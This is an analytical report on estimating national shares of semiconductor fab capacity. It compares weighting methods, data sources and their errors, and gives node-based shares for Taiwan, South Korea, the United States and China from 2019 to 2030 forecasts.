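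The density total multiplies wafers by millions of transistors per square millimetre. It leaves out wafer area, which would multiply both totals equally. A is the larger producer by raw count but the smaller by every other measure. The last column shows how weighting magnifies errors about advanced capacity. Removing 10,000 wafers hardly changes A's raw share but nearly halves its density-weighted share.

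**Transistor density.** Weighting wafers by transistor density treats a transistor as worth the same on any wafer. The main advantage of this weight is that it is stable, because the density of an existing process doesn't change with the market. It works best when all the wafers carry the same kind of chip, which is another reason to leave memory out. But as the first section showed, it exaggerates how much a new node helps AI programs. In the example, one of B's advanced wafers counts as much as 20 old ones, but it probably wouldn't do 20 times as much useful AI work.

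**Wafer price.** A price weight assumes that a wafer's price reflects its worth. It gives old capacity more credit than a density weight does. A's 90,000 old wafers make up 73% of its total by price and 47% by density. A price weight can also cover chips for which density means little, such as power components, so it is a reasonable choice for questions about economic value.

Foundries rarely publish their prices, so most figures are estimates. The best documented estimates come from the 2020 report *AI Chips*, in which Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET modelled TSMC's prices for one chip made at successive nodes. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces their figures. The rows below for chips per wafer, relative price and relative density, and the percentages in the last row, come from dividing one of those figures by another.

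| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 300 mm wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |
| Price relative to 16/12 nm | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Density relative to 16/12 nm | 1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Investment per wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
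| Part of that investment used up in 2020 | 9% | 11% | 16% | 25% |

The chip has the same number of transistors at every node, so the number of chips that fit on a wafer measures transistor density. From 16 nm to 5 nm, the price of a wafer rises by a factor of 4.3 and transistor density by a factor of 5.9. Weighting wafers by price instead of density would therefore narrow the measured gap between a country with 16 nm fabs and one with 5 nm fabs.

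The prices in this model mostly reflect the age of the fabs. At every node, Khan and Mann set other costs and profit at three times the capital used up that year. A 5 nm wafer needs only 1.5 times the investment of a 16 nm wafer. The rest of the price gap, a factor of 2.9, arises because the 16 nm equipment has already lost most of its value. If wafers were weighted by these prices, a country's share would fall as its fabs aged, even if they kept making the same chips.

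The model's cost estimates have also drawn criticism. The industry site SemiWiki estimated TSMC's capital costs from spending at individual fabs. Its estimates are close to CSET's at 90 nm, but the gap grows steadily at smaller nodes, which count most in a weighted share.

For more recent prices, HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites Taiwanese press reports of $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and about $30,000 for a 2 nm one. The 2 nm wafer therefore costs 50% to 67% more, while TSMC claims a density gain of about 20%. So weighting by price widens the gap between countries at the newest nodes, whereas it narrowed the gap in the 2020 model. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* describes the figure in its title as a rumour, which is a weak basis for a national statistic. In the invented example, raising the price of the most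 advanced wafers from $18,000 to $30,000 cuts A's share from 32.2% to 22.7%, even though nothing has changed in any fab.

A foundry's revenue per wafer is a weaker basis for weights than wafer prices, even though listed companies publish their revenue, because it mixes the effect of the node with the company's market position and product range. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports that in 2019 TSMC was the only pure-play foundry with a 7 nm process, and the only one with higher revenue per wafer than in 2014. Neither wafer prices nor revenue per wafer works well for companies that make their own designs, because they don't sell wafers. A user who needs price weights should take them all from one source and one date. One possible source is the commercial price model that TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026)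 applies to the 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes.

**Computing performance.** A chip's computing performance depends on its designer as well as the fab, so it is a flawed way to weight wafers, though it seems the most direct one for AI. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100. The P100 was made on a 16 nm node and the GB300 on a node in TSMC's 5 nm family. The 2020 model implies that this step increased density about sixfold, so most of the improvement must come from other sources, including better circuits, less precise number formats and more silicon in each product.

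A performance weight would credit gains from chip design to the country with the fab. Taiwan's share would rise whenever Nvidia's engineers in California improved a design, even if TSMC's process stayed the same. *Defying Moore* argues that specialised 12 nm chips can outperform 7 nm and 5 nm chips on deep-learning tasks. If that is right, a country with older fabs and good designers could produce more AI computing than a node-based share suggests. To measure manufacturing, it is better to compare the same design at different nodes, and to add design quality later when estimating the output of finished AI chips.

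**Energy efficiency.** Khan and Mann's model also shows how an efficiency weight could work. They took the P100's specifications, assumed a chip with 90.7 billion transistors, which would need a larger die or several dies at older nodes, and estimated the cost of making it and running it for three years. Manufacturing costs differ little between recent nodes, as the prices per chip show. Electricity is the main reason for the tenfold cost gap between old and state-of-the-art chips, a gap that also appears in Khan's *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020).

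An efficiency weight based on this reasoning assumes that electricity is the main cost of computing. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* puts the model's full cost of a 5 nm chip at $426, including design, packaging and testing. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running one for three years would cost about $2,600, six times the modelled chip's cost. But buyers pay tens of thousands of dollars for a leading AI chip, so electricity is a small part of their total cost. The model fits a country making its own chips at cost better than it fits a company buying them from Nvidia.

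A weight built this way would also change with electricity prices, which have nothing to do with fabs. Suppose an old chip costs $500 to make and $6,000 to power, while a new one that does the same work costs $400 to make and $600 to power. The old chip is 6.5 times as expensive overall. If electricity cost half as much, it would be five times as expensive.

Efficiency doesn't improve at a single rate either. According to *Exstill*, the energy needed to send a signal along a given length of wire fell by less than a factor of 2 between 45 nm and 7 nm, compared with up to 4.3 for arithmetic and no improvement for external memory. A 7 nm wafer could thus have a weight of anywhere from 1 to 4.3 relative to a 45 nm one, depending on the workload. Weighting by density, which doubles with each node, would give 32. *Exstill* adds that a new node's extra transistors do little to speed up AI work that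 consists of long chains of small steps, each of which needs the previous result. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) also finds that the energy costs of on-chip memory have been falling more slowly. An efficiency weight therefore suits only a stated workload, and no single set of values could serve as a general national index.

A cut-off share gives every wafer at or below the chosen node a weight of one and every other wafer a weight of zero. This makes the share easy to check but leaves out most of the industry. Khan calculates that only 8.5% of world fab capacity in 2019 could make state-of-the-art AI chips, which he defines as those at 16 nm or below.

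The result can depend heavily on the cut-off chosen. The next table applies four cut-offs to each location's logic capacity in Hunt's data for 2021.

| Cut-off | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≤5 nm | 67% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| ≤7 nm | 74% | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| ≤10 nm | 52% | 17% | 19% | 0% |
| ≤16 nm | 38% | 9% | 30% | 5% |

Moving the cut-off from 7 nm to 16 nm lowers Taiwan's share from 74% to 38% and raises the American share from 8% to 30%. The 8% consists entirely of Intel capacity that was not yet commercially available. Node labels also affect the shares, because Intel's 10 nm fabs are comparable to its rivals' 7 nm ones. Including Intel's 10 nm fabs in the United States and Israel in the 7 nm group cuts Taiwan's share from 74% to about 55% and raises the American share to 19%. Defining the cut-off by density instead of by label would avoid this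 problem.

A fixed cut-off also becomes easier to meet over time. Khan chose 16 nm because it covered the four most advanced generations, using technology up to five years old. In 2026 the four most advanced full generations are 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm, but the five-year rule would exclude 7 nm and 5 nm, which are both older than that. An analyst comparing several years should use either the old cut-off or the new one for every year, because changing it partway through would create a false rise or fall.

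Combining a cut-off with a density weight avoids the main weakness of each. The cut-off removes old capacity that is irrelevant to AI, and the weight separates a fab that just meets the cut-off from one several generations ahead. In the invented example, A's share of advanced wafers falls from 20% to 11% when they are weighted by density. Khan and Flynn's 1.1% for China at 16 nm and below is a figure of this kind. To measure who can make AI processors, the most useful version would cover logic fabs in production, give results by both owner and location, and report the share both with and without the density weight.

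## Capacity data and its errors

To calculate such a share, an analyst needs each fab's owner, location, chip type, wafer size, node and monthly capacity. Chipmakers publish only some of this, so data providers collect what they can and estimate the rest. Most of the national shares discussed so far depend on one provider, SEMI.

### Where the numbers come from

SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 fabs and production lines in its third-quarter 2026 edition, including 150 future projects with varying chances of starting volume production. SEMI follows each fab through company executives, site visits, financial statements and press releases, and fills the gaps with what it calls "best-educated estimates". A single copy costs non-members $5,600. According to an older description, the spreadsheet gives each fab's status, wafer size and product type, and its capacity and node for every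 quarter. Khan and Flynn used the smallest node planned for each fab, but the quarterly figures should let an analyst use the current one.

TechInsights sells a rival database that covers only 300 mm fabs. The database tracks more than 300 of them from 2010 to 2030 and records which can use EUV, according to *Global 300mm Fab Capacity Trends and Strategic Outlook* (TechInsights, 2025). SEMI expected China to have capacity for 2.4 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026, or 25% of the world total. That implies 9.6 million worldwide, or 21.6 million in 200 mm equivalents. For all wafer sizes, SEMI (2024) forecast 33.7 million 200 mm equivalents a month in 2025. A 300 mm tracker therefore misses about a third of world capacity but almost none of the advanced part, since the OECD reports that today's advanced logic and memory fabs all use 300 mm wafers.

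TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, publishes estimates for foundries only, so its figures leave out memory and most of the fabs that companies run for their own chips. TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) put China at 26% of foundry capacity in 2023. SEMI put it at 22% of 300 mm capacity in 2022. A news report could call either figure "China's share of chip capacity", but the difference between them doesn't measure growth because they cover different sets of fabs.

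Company filings are the most direct source, but each company chooses its own units and rarely splits its capacity by node.

| Source | Capacity as published | 200 mm equivalents a month |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2025 | over 17 million 300 mm equivalents a year | over 3.19 million |
| SMIC, third quarter of 2026 | 1.116 million 200 mm equivalents a month | 1.116 million |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta (New York) | 400,000 300 mm wafers a year | 75,000 |

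The SMIC figure comes from UDN's *中芯好猛Q3獲利增1.2倍 三項業務爆發推升*, a Taiwanese news report on the company's results. The Malta figure comes from GlobalFoundries' *GF At A Glance* (2026). TSMC's total includes fabs in China, Japan and the United States, so it can't be used as a figure for Taiwan. The number of fabs also depends on the definition. TSMC's 2025 annual report lists four very large 300 mm fabs in Taiwan, while its web page *Fab Capacity* lists six and gives the same capacity total.

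The OECD's Semiconductor Production Database of 2025 merges several of these sources. It covers 1,433 fabs, including 145 research and pilot lines. In September 2025, 1,326 of the fabs were in production, 53 were under construction and 54 were planned. The OECD combined SEMI's data for the third quarter of 2025 with TechInsights' 300 mm data from September 2024 and another TechInsights database from summer 2023, then corrected and supplemented them with its own research. Some entries may therefore be two years older than others. The OECD publishes only totals for each economy because its agreements with the data providers bar it from revealing figures for individual firms.

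To compare nodes, the OECD sorts fabs into seven ranges. It describes the first six, which leaves 300 nm and above as the seventh.

| Range | Main nodes | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 nm | 3, 4, 5 nm | AI chips, phone and server processors |
| 6 to below 22 nm | 7, 10, 12, 14/16 nm | mostly memory, some logic |
| 22 to below 45 nm | 22, 28, 32, 40 nm | microcontrollers and many other chips |
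| 45 to below 90 nm | 45, 55, 65, 80 nm | radio chips, microcontrollers |
| 90 to below 180 nm | 90, 110, 130, 150 nm | power management, analog |
| 180 to below 300 nm | 180, 220, 250 nm | power, analog |
| 300 nm and above | older nodes | not described |

Node ranges hide some of the disagreement between sources about exact nodes, but they are too wide for precise weighting. The second range, for example, includes both 7 nm and 16 nm, although a 16 nm logic wafer should get only about a third of the weight of a 7 nm one. The chip type is missing for 375 fabs, about a quarter of the database, so separating logic from memory takes extra work.

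### How the sources disagree

The OECD compared the logic nodes that two companies say they offer with the ones listed in the databases.

| Company | Source | Nodes listed (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's foundry business | Company website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| | SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| | TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |
| GlobalFoundries | Company | 12, 22, 28, 40, 45, 55, 90, 130 |
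| | SEMI | 9, 12, 22, 40, 45, 90, 180 |

Only 3 nm and 28 nm appear in all three lists for Samsung. TechInsights' tracker leaves out 200 mm fabs, which is probably why it has none of Samsung's oldest nodes. SEMI gives one feature size per fab, often the smallest, so a fab that runs 3, 4 and 5 nm may appear only under 3 nm. This doesn't explain why SEMI lists GlobalFoundries at 9 nm, because the company offers nothing below 12 nm. If density scaled with the inverse square of the node label, 12 nm capacity wrongly listed at 9 nm would get 1.8 times the weight it should.

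The databases also differ on individual fabs. The OECD describes how SEMI might list a fab at 40 nm while TechInsights lists the same fab at 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm and estimates the capacity at each. TechInsights' breakdown is more useful for weighting, although its estimates are rough.

Published summaries can introduce further errors. The Federal Reserve, whose figures also come from SEMI, gives legacy, advanced and cutting-edge nodes 69%, 37% and 4% of world capacity, a total of 110%. The 37% may be a misprint for 27%, which would make the total 100%. When these figures are used to weight South Korea's share of each group, its raw share is 15.7% with the published weights scaled down to total 100%, and 13.8% with 27% in place of 37%. Checking that a table's shares add up to 100% before using it can catch errors like this.

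### The smallest-node error

Crediting a whole fab to its smallest node can distort a weighted share more than any other error in the data. In the two-country example from the previous section, A makes 90,000 old wafers a month and 10,000 advanced ones, while B makes 20,000 old wafers and 40,000 that are twice as dense as A's best. If each country has a single fab and the database lists only its smallest node, A is credited with 100,000 advanced wafers a month instead of 10,000, and B with 60,000 instead of 40,000.

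| | A's density total | B's density total | A's weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual node mix | 1.9 million | 8.2 million | 18.8% |
| Every wafer at the fab's smallest node | 10.0 million | 12.0 million | 45.5% |

A's total rises by a factor of 5.3 and B's by 1.5, because A has far more old capacity that is wrongly counted as advanced. The error distorts the cut-off share even more, raising it from 20% to 62.5%. This equals A's raw share, because every wafer now passes the cut-off.

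The error can also understate A's share. If the database lists A's advanced line as a separate fab and only B's fab is mixed, A's weighted share falls to 13.7%. Listing each production line separately reduces the error. A sudden rise in a country's advanced capacity without much new equipment or total capacity suggests that one new line has changed the node listed for a whole site.

The OECD's finding that 96% of fabs able to make advanced logic make nothing else may partly reflect how the data are recorded. A database with one node per fab would make a site with 14 nm and 28 nm lines look purely advanced. The finding also doesn't rule out fabs that mix several advanced nodes. techsoda (2026), in *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, reports that TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and shifting capacity among 7, 5 and 3 nm as needed. By TSMC's density claims, a 3 nm wafer gets about 60% more weight than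 a 5 nm wafer, so even a correct breakdown by node soon goes out of date.

### Other errors and how to spot them

The next table applies six other problems to the same example, one at a time. The uncorrected share is 18.8% in every row.

| What the data miss | A's share after correction |
|---|---|
| A's advanced node is 30% less dense than its label suggests | 16.3% |
| A's old wafers are 200 mm, and nobody converted them | 14.6% |
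| A's fabs run at 68% of capacity and B's at 97% | 14.0% |
| A's yield is 50% and B's is 90% | 11.4% |
| A's advanced wafers are only planned | 9.9% |
| A has an undisclosed fab with 10,000 more advanced wafers | 26.1% |

**Node names.** TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) groups new processes from Intel, Samsung and TSMC together as 2 nm, which hides any difference in density. The report also forecast TSMC's first 2 nm device for the third quarter of 2026, but production had begun in 2025, and the node already made up 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026). Whether TSMC had 2 nm capacity at the start of 2026 depends on which of these events marks the start of the node. Using a density for each company's process and one rule for when a node begins avoids both problems.

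**Wafer sizes.** Confusing wafer sizes often makes two estimates for the same fab differ by a factor of about 2.25. SMIC's *Interim Report* (2026) states that the company converts its 300 mm wafers by exactly that factor, while TSMC reports 300 mm equivalents. A factor near 12 suggests that someone confused monthly and yearly figures, and one near 27 (12 × 2.25) suggests both mistakes.

**Nameplate capacity.** A fab's actual production can be well below its nameplate (installed) capacity or slightly above it. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) reports that SMIC used 68.1% of its capacity in early 2023 and 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, reported 102.8%. New equipment and maintenance also affect utilisation. In the third quarter of 2022, SMIC's utilisation fell to 92.1% as it added 32,000 wafers of monthly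 capacity while some of its lines were down for annual maintenance, though weaker demand also contributed (SMIC, 2022).

Dividing shipments by capacity gives only a rough estimate of utilisation. SMIC shipped 3.033 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, about 91% of three times its stated monthly capacity, but The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* gives its utilisation as 97.3%. The difference is probably because wafers take months to finish, so a growing company's shipments reflect earlier, lower production.

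**Yield.** Capacity databases don't show poor yield. The signs of it are fewer working chips than a company's wafers should provide, or an unusually high cost per chip. In UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼* (2026), Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, says SMIC's advanced nodes have low yields and high costs. He gives no yield figure, and as an official of a rival government he isn't a neutral source. An analyst without a credible yield figure should show results for several assumed yields.

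**Plans.** A planned fab may disappear from a later edition of the same database. The OECD gives the example of an ams-OSRAM project in Kulim, Malaysia. It had a high likelihood of operating in the 2023 data, but the company scaled it back in 2024 and the data no longer show it starting soon. Plans for Intel's fab in Magdeburg and Samsung's in Pyeongtaek changed similarly. Targets for existing fabs can also be mistaken for installed capacity. For example, Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, a market analysis from the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC raised its 3 nm target to 165,000 wafers a month.

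The OECD's definition of "in production" includes the first test wafers, which creates the opposite risk of counting a new fab's full capacity too soon. When TSMC wrote its 2025 annual report, the building for its second Arizona fab was finished but still being equipped, so the fab belonged in the "under construction" category. It will count as in production once it processes its first wafers, even though volume production may be months away.

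**Undisclosed fabs.** The OECD thinks that China's real capacity is probably higher than its estimate, because Chinese companies have little reason to publish details while other governments complain of overcapacity. In some cases, data providers added Chinese investments only after news reports revealed them. The journal American Affairs reports that China's semiconductor industry association warned insiders not to share technical information with the media or outside consultants. Providers tend to add hidden capacity later, by raising their figures for past years. Comparing old and new editions of a database shows roughly how large these revisions have been.

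Ownership records can be wrong as well, which affects national shares when capacity is assigned by company headquarters. STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its legal headquarters in Switzerland and runs fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial databases list it as Swiss or Italian, according to the OECD.

### Calculating a range

Because of these errors, a single figure with a decimal place looks more certain than it is. The OECD argues that confidence intervals would not be meaningful for its data, because the data providers' estimates reflect informed assumptions, not repeated measurements. An analyst can still calculate how much the share changes under different plausible assumptions, as long as they don't present the result as a statistical interval.

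The first step is to estimate a low and a high capacity for each fab. These estimates usually come from the company's own figure, the databases and any reports of expansion, converted to the same wafer size. Both exclude fabs that are not yet in production. The second step is to estimate a low and a high node mix for each fab, meaning the smallest and largest plausible share of its capacity at the most advanced node. TechInsights' breakdown can provide a starting point for 300 mm fabs. Assigning all of a fab's capacity to its smallest node gives an absolute upper limit, but this is rarely a plausible high estimate.

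The lowest share for a country combines its own low total with everyone else's high total:

Low share = country's low total ÷ (country's low total + all other countries' high totals)

The highest share reverses the two. Suppose A's capacity in the example is uncertain by 10% and B's by 5%, and each country's advanced capacity could be 5,000 wafers higher or lower.

| | Wafers a month | Of which advanced | Density total |
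|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 90,000 | 5,000 | 1.35 million |
| A, high | 110,000 | 15,000 | 2.45 million |
| B, low | 57,000 | 35,000 | 7.22 million |
| B, high | 63,000 | 45,000 | 9.18 million |

A's share is then between 12.8% and 25.3%. Nearly all of this range comes from the node mix. With capacity fixed, uncertainty about the mix gives a range of 13.7% to 24.5%. With the mix fixed at 10,000 and 40,000 advanced wafers, uncertainty about total capacity gives only 17.9% to 19.7%. An analyst with limited time should therefore first find out how mixed sites divide their wafers, starting with the largest advanced ones.

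If the errors in hundreds of fab estimates are independent, the full range will be too wide, because the estimates are unlikely to all be too low in one country and too high everywhere else. But some errors affect many fabs at once. If a density table overstates the density of one company's process, every fab running that process gets too much weight, and adding more fabs doesn't cancel the error. Recalculating the share with a second density table is better than assuming that such errors average out.

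### Checking against revenue, equipment and finished chips

Comparing a capacity estimate with revenue can show whether it is far too high or too low. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC had sales of $33.72 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) attributes 28% of wafer revenue to 3 nm. If all sales came from wafers, 3 nm would have brought in $9.4 billion. At the reported price of $18,000 to $20,000 per wafer, that is 157,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. Some sales come from packaging and other services, and if these made up a tenth, the estimate would fall to between 142,000 and 157,000. That range is close to the target of 165,000 reported by Zeng, so the target is at least plausible, while an estimate of 300,000 would need some explanation.

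The same figures show why revenue share can't substitute for capacity share. TSMC shipped 3.96 million wafers that quarter, so 3 nm made up about 12% to 13% of them, less than half its share of revenue. National comparisons have the same problem. TSMC's sales per wafer that quarter were about $8,500, compared with about $2,400 at SMIC in the third quarter of 2026, after conversion to 300 mm. This difference is consistent with most of SMIC's output being on old nodes, but it could also reflect low prices, because SMIC's co-chief executive says its prices are still far below those of industry leaders.

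SMIC's share of world foundry revenue, for example, was between 5.3% and 5.7% every year from 2022 to 2025, according to TrendForce figures reported by UDN. SMIC's revenue grew by almost half from 2023 to 2025, but sales of expensive advanced chips elsewhere grew about as fast. The flat share therefore doesn't mean that SMIC stopped adding capacity.

Analysts can use equipment imports to help find capacity that companies haven't disclosed. In the CSET cost model described earlier, 7 nm production needs $14,267 of investment per wafer of yearly capacity, so a line for 10,000 wafers a month would need about $1.7 billion. Khan and Flynn cite two estimates of equipment's share of a fab's cost, 57% and up to 80%, which would put the equipment at $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion. If a country imports $1 billion more equipment than its known fabs can account for, the excess could support roughly 7,000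 to 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. The estimate is rough, particularly because SemiWiki's criticism of the model applies most to small nodes.

Imports can exceed new capacity for ordinary reasons too. Companies stockpile equipment before export controls take effect, replace old machines and equip research lines, and foreign-owned fabs also import equipment. Most machines work for several nodes. Immersion lithography, the most advanced form of DUV, is used for nodes from about 40 nm down to 7 nm, so it is hard to infer the node mix from the value of imports. EUV machines are more informative, since any estimate of large capacity at 5 nm and below in a country without them needs strong evidence.

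Estimates of capacity based on equipment imports are too low when fabs also use domestic equipment. The toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims that its machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese chipmakers, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The report includes no independent confirmation of the figure. The claim concerns dry lithography, and chips at 40 nm and below require immersion lithography, so leaving out these machines probably affects estimates of old capacity more than advanced capacity.

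A teardown, in which engineers open a finished chip and measure its circuits, provides better evidence about the node. It can show that a company has a process and give a density to replace the one implied by the label. It can't show how many wafers the company makes or what fraction of the chips work, so a working chip could come from a large, efficient fab or a small one with terrible yields. American Affairs cautions that teardowns have led to claims that SMIC is only three years behind TSMC, and that such claims can mislead.

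Combining a teardown with sales figures gives a rough estimate of production volume. Suppose a company sells 12 million phones a year, each with a 100 mm² processor. A 300 mm wafer holds about 640 complete dies of that size. The phones require about 1,700 wafers a month at a yield of 90%, or about 3,100 at 50%. A capacity estimate below 1,700 wafers a month would be too low unless the company had used stockpiled chips or bought them from another foundry. A much higher estimate could be right, because the same fab may make other products or have idle lines.

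## National shares from 2023 to 2026

Recent publications give each country's share of capacity by group of nodes, not as a single weighted figure. Depending on the source, the United States has from none to a quarter of the world's "advanced" capacity, so a share is of little use without its date, its definition of "advanced" and the kinds of fab it covers.

### Shares by node

Fabs in China had 1.6% of world wafer capacity in early 1996 and fabs in the United States had 24.8%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*. China passed Taiwan in early 2021, and by the third quarter of 2023 it had 25.8%, compared with 18.7% for Taiwan, 16.8% for South Korea and 9.2% for the United States. The breakdown by node for that quarter is much less favourable to China.

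| Location | 28 nm and above | 6 to 27 nm | 5 nm and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30.2% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Taiwan | 15.2% | 19.5% | 51.9% |
| South Korea | 5.5% | 34.4% | 18.2% |
| United States | 11.7% | 6.9% | 14.8% |
| Rest of the world | 37.4% | 21.6% | 15.2% |

China's 17.6% in the middle group probably comes mostly from memory chips. In September 2025, the OECD counted 2.37 million wafers a month of DRAM and flash capacity in China, in 200 mm equivalents. That was six times the country's capacity for logic below 20 nm. Samsung and SK Hynix own part of that memory capacity.

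China's share at 5 nm and below is zero partly because of how SMIC's newest process, N+3, is classified. SMIC uses it to make the Kirin 9030, a phone processor designed by Huawei. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes N+3 as a 7 nm-class process and reports that a teardown found higher density but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals achieve. If a database listed N+3 at 5 nm, China's share there would rise above zero with no change in the wafers produced.

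The American share of that group may include capacity that was not yet in volume production. Some of the Federal Reserve's dates for the smallest nodes at SMIC and TSMC are also too early. It lists SMIC at 8 to 10 nm in February 2018, before the company had introduced its 14 nm node, and TSMC at 4 to 5 nm in August 2019, before mass production of 5 nm chips began in 2020.

Three other sources define advanced capacity differently. TrendForce counts only foundries and includes everything at 16/14 nm and below. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a report by Boston Consulting Group and the US industry association, counts logic newer than 10 nm and leaves out research fabs and very small ones. The OECD counts all logic fabs below 20 nm and gives wafer numbers rather than shares. The shares in the last row use a world total of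 about 3.46 million wafers a month, calculated from the OECD's figures of 48 such fabs with an average capacity of 72,000.

| Source | Date of data | What counts as advanced | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 2022 | Logic newer than 10 nm | 69% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Federal Reserve | Third quarter of 2023 | All chips at 5 nm and below | 52% | 18% | 15% | 0% |
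| TrendForce | 2023 | Foundries at 16/14 nm and below | 68% | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| OECD | September 2025 | Logic below 20 nm | 45% | under 11% | 24% | 11% |

All four sources assign fabs to countries by location, so their figures differ because of dates and definitions. Much of the variation in the American share comes from how they treat Intel. A cut-off at "newer than 10 nm" excludes Intel's 10 nm fabs, despite their high transistor density. TrendForce leaves out most of Intel's capacity because Intel uses it for its own chips, while the OECD includes it. Taiwan's share in TrendForce's figures rises from 68% to nearly 80% if only capacity at 7 nm and below is counted.

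China's share is much higher for older chips. The OECD's fab numbers imply that China had about 37% of the world's capacity for logic at 20 nm and above in September 2025, and Taiwan 22%. Chinese fabs under construction or planned would add another 0.81 million wafers a month, three times as much as those in Japan and Germany combined. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* puts China's share of world foundry capacity at all nodes above 26% in 2025. Yole had published a figure of 21% the year before.

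### A weighted share for 2023

The group sizes in the Federal Reserve's table are 69%, 37% and 4%, which add up to 110%, so an analyst has to correct them before using the table to calculate a weighted share. The 37% may be an error for 27%. If not, the 69% should probably be 59%. The country totals in the same note help to identify the wrong figure, because multiplying a country's share of each group by the group's size and adding the results should give its share of all capacity.

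| Group sizes | China | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59%, 37%, 4% | 24.3% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 69%, 27%, 4% | 25.6% | 17.9% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Published country total | 25.8% | 18.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% |

Neither version fits exactly, but the one with 59% is closer overall. With 27% for the middle group, South Korea's total is three points too low.

Each group then needs a density. The weights can come from two CSET figures, its rule of thumb that density doubles with each node and its cost model, in which a 5 nm wafer carries 5.9 times as many transistors as a 16 nm one. It is harder to choose which node should represent a group that covers many. The table below shows several options for group sizes of 59%, 37% and 4%.

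| Nodes representing the three groups | Weights | China | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw share) | 1, 1, 1 | 24.3% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 28, 16 and 5 nm | 1, 4, 24 | 14.5% | 28.9% | 23.6% | 10.3% |
| 65, 16 and 5 nm | 1, 16, 94 | 11.9% | 31.1% | 26.8% | 10.1% |
| 65, 7 and 5 nm | 1, 53, 94 | 15.1% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 8.3% |
| Round numbers, for comparison | 1, 10, 40 | 14.1% | 27.9% | 27.1% | 9.5% |

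China's weighted share is 12% to 15% in every case, or roughly half to three-fifths of its raw share. The possible misprint has little effect on these shares. With a middle group of 27% and the round weights, China has 13.7% and Taiwan 29.3%.

These shares probably overstate China's position, because every wafer between 6 and 27 nm gets the same weight. Taiwan makes 7 nm logic in this range, while much of China's capacity is memory or older logic. If half of Taiwan's wafers in the group were 7 nm and all other wafers in the group worldwide were equivalent to 16 nm, China's share in the third row would fall from 11.9% to 10.5%. Memory also accounts for much of the result, as South Korea's high share shows.

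The estimates of China's weighted share, 3% for 2019 and 12% or more for 2023, are not directly comparable. Khan and Flynn's figure by location was 6.1%, and they weighted each node separately and included planned nodes.

Even the raw shares differ between sources. Khan and Flynn put China at 22.6% by location, using the May 2019 edition of SEMI's database. The Federal Reserve's figure for the same month, also from SEMI, is 16.8%. Chinese capacity that was only planned in 2019 may explain much of this gap. Comparing Khan and Flynn's 22.6% with the Federal Reserve's 25.8% for 2023 would suggest that China gained about three percentage points in four years, but the Federal Reserve's own series shows a gain of nine.

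Logic capacity alone is a better measure of China's progress. In Hunt's 2021 data, China had 5% of the world's logic capacity at 16 nm and below, Taiwan 38% and the United States 30%. The OECD's data for 2025 imply 11%, 45% and 24% for logic below 20 nm. The two cut-offs cover almost the same nodes, and both datasets assign capacity by fab location and draw heavily on SEMI. China's share of advanced logic capacity therefore seems to have roughly doubled in four years, although some of the increase could come from mixed fabs counted as entirely advanced.

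### Projections for Taiwan and the United States

TrendForce has repeatedly lowered its forecast of Taiwan's share of advanced capacity and raised its forecast of the United States' share. The rows for 2021 and for the earlier 2030 forecast come from TrendForce (2025). SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports the later forecast.

| Year | Forecast published | Taiwan | United States |
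|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 71% | not given |
| 2023 | – | 68% | 12% |
| 2027 | December 2023 | 60% | 17% |
| 2030 | March 2025 | 58% | 22% |
| 2030 | December 2025 | 55% | 28% |

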